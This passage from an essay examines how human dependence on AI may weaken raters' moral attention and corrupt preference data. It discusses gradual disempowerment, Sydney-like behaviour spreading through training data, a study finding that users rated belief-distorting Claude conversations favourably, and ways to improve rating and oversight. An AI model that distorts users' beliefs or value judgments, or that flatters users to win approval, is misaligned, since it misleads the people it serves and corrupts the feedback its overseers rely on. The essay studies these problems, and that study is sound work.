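Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* what such loops could mean for a whole society. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, create, pay taxes and obey laws. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. They also expect people to rely increasingly on AI systems to choose and interpret what they read and watch. AI-made works are then used as training data.

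One of their examples is Sydney, the volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Researchers could then easily get some unrelated models to behave like Sydney. Plans that leave out an aunt's wishes could spread the same way but attract far less attention, because nobody would post one as a curiosity.

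Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require people to become less perceptive. A worker replaced by AI may see exactly what is going wrong but no longer have the bargaining power to change it. That is closer to moral distress than to a loss of moral attention. A loss of attention would make matters worse, because people who still had a vote or a veto might see no reason to use it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The problem with ratings does not depend on that assumption, because it could arise with the training methods developers already use.

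### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* investigates how often people already hand over their judgment. Two of its four authors also worked on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. The study used AI models to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from one week in December 2025, by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Anthropic reports severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300. The Decoder puts the rate at 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent.

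Where value judgments were at risk, nearly all users had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few argued with the answer. Someone who asks this has already noticed a moral question, so the study is better evidence about delegating judgment than about failing to notice. The researchers found no user in the December sample whose value judgments had actually become distorted. But they could detect distortion only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, which someone who had stopped noticing would be unlikely to do.

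User ratings are more relevant to training. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually come to believe something false, and most of those users expressed no regret. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user had acted or judged against their own values. This fits the idea that users mark down only the harm they notice, although their ratings applied to whole conversations and might have reflected something else.

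The researchers also tested whether a reward model (their "preference model") would encourage such answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and used the model to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much, which suggests that the reward model did not simply reproduce users' apparent tastes or counteract them.

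According to the paper, losing a skill is not always disempowering. People who can no longer navigate by the stars lose little if they have satellite navigation. The loss matters when the skill is integral to perceiving the world accurately, sensing what one values or acting on it. Moral attention is probably as clear an example of such a skill as any.

### Could moral AI undermine its own demand?

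Ao and Wu study a different way AI could change the values people supply. Their model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people do well if both cooperate, but each can do better by defecting when the other cooperates. Some people are selfish and always defect if they can. Others, the conditional cooperators, want to cooperate if they expect their partner to. Each player can use either a "moral AI" that always cooperates or an unconstrained AI that lets the player choose, and can see which kind the other is using.

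In one numerical example, mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation, on top of the payment. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. With moral AI, some cooperation becomes possible once they exceed one sixth of the population, because choosing the AI proves that a player will cooperate.

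But selfish people can see this too. If 30 per cent of the population are conditional cooperators, about half of them use the moral AI in the model. Its users earn 0.9 on average, other conditional cooperators 1.32 and selfish people 1.64. Ao and Wu assume that preferences which earn more become more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls towards one sixth, and demand for the moral AI falls to zero.

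Nobody in this model becomes less attentive. Ao and Wu write that the change is an evolutionary effect "rather than a within-person erosion of moral preferences". All the players understand the game, and the selfish ones know whom they are exploiting. If something similar happened among real raters, a test of moral attention might find no decline. The raters would still notice the flaw in the aunt's plan, but fewer would care.

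The result also depends on people having to deal with everyone they meet. If they can refuse, there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't. Selfish people gain no advantage in that equilibrium, but others still favour them.

### Could developers get better judgments?

Developers could collect value judgments before people come to depend on AI. Qiu and colleagues criticise developers for treating preference data as if AI had not influenced it, and early ratings would largely avoid that problem. But early raters judged short replies from early chatbots, and never had to decide whether an agent should cancel a patient's transport to save money. People's values also change, sometimes for the better, and an AI trained only on old ratings could preserve views that its users have since rejected. People also missed things before AI, as the television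 viewers in Jordan's review showed. Early ratings may be most useful as a baseline, since a developer could give the same pairs of answers to new raters every year and see whether their choices change.

Developers could also recruit raters who seldom use AI. If, hypothetically, 40 per cent of heavy users and 80 per cent of light users noticed the flaw in the aunt's plan, a quarter of the raters would have to be light users for half the group to notice. No study has found that light users notice more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that independent raters should be less likely to reward flattery than users rating answers to their own questions. That might help with a plan for somebody's aunt, since a stranger has no stake in the nephew's convenience. But light users hired to compare AI answers all day would soon become heavy users. If reading AI output dulls attention,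 developers would have to limit raters' hours or keep replacing them.

An AI could point out flaws that raters miss, much as it could prompt a nurse to reflect. If it showed the flaw to half the raters who had overlooked it, and they agreed, the share of raters who noticed it would rise from 40 to 70 per cent and A would win only 41 per cent of comparisons. A little evidence comes from business software. In *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), reviewers working with an AI did better than reviewers working alone mainly in precision, the share of reported problems that were real. Pointing out missed flaws would improve recall, the share of real problems that are reported. In recall, the assisted reviewers mainly outperformed the AI working alone, which suggests that people were finding problems the AI had missed. The comparison was observational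 and did not concern moral problems.

The AI may also have the same blind spots as the raters it learned from. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models can inherit and amplify the flaws of the AI evaluators that supervise them. The timing of the AI's input matters too. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that people who see a machine's answer before forming their own opinion give contaminated judgments, and that the errors compound if developers train on those judgments. Raters could record their choice before seeing the AI's concerns. The developer would then have both judgments and could count how often the AI identified a real problem.

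Written principles are the most promising way around the problem, because a company needs only a few attentive people to write them. One author's insight can be enough, whereas many raters must notice a flaw in an answer. If five authors each independently have a 40 per cent chance of thinking about an elderly relative's wishes, the chance that at least one of them does is 92 per cent. Authors who share an employer and a background will be less independent, and whoever thinks of the problem still has to persuade the others to include it.

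Dietz recommends a similar division of labour for evaluating AI output, in which human experts decide what information matters and an AI only checks whether each answer contains it. A checklist item such as "suggests asking the relative what she wants" would reliably catch the flaw in A, but not the flaw in a plan that asks the aunt and then ignores her reply. A broader principle would cover both plans, but the AI evaluator would then have to detect the flaws itself, and it may have been trained partly on ratings from people who missed such things.

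Principles also need revision as AI takes on new tasks, and the people who write them will not see most of what goes wrong. They depend on reports from users, approvers and people like the aunt, who may never know that an AI wrote the plan. A company could interview some of the people affected by its AI's plans and check whether their complaints match anything its raters had noticed.
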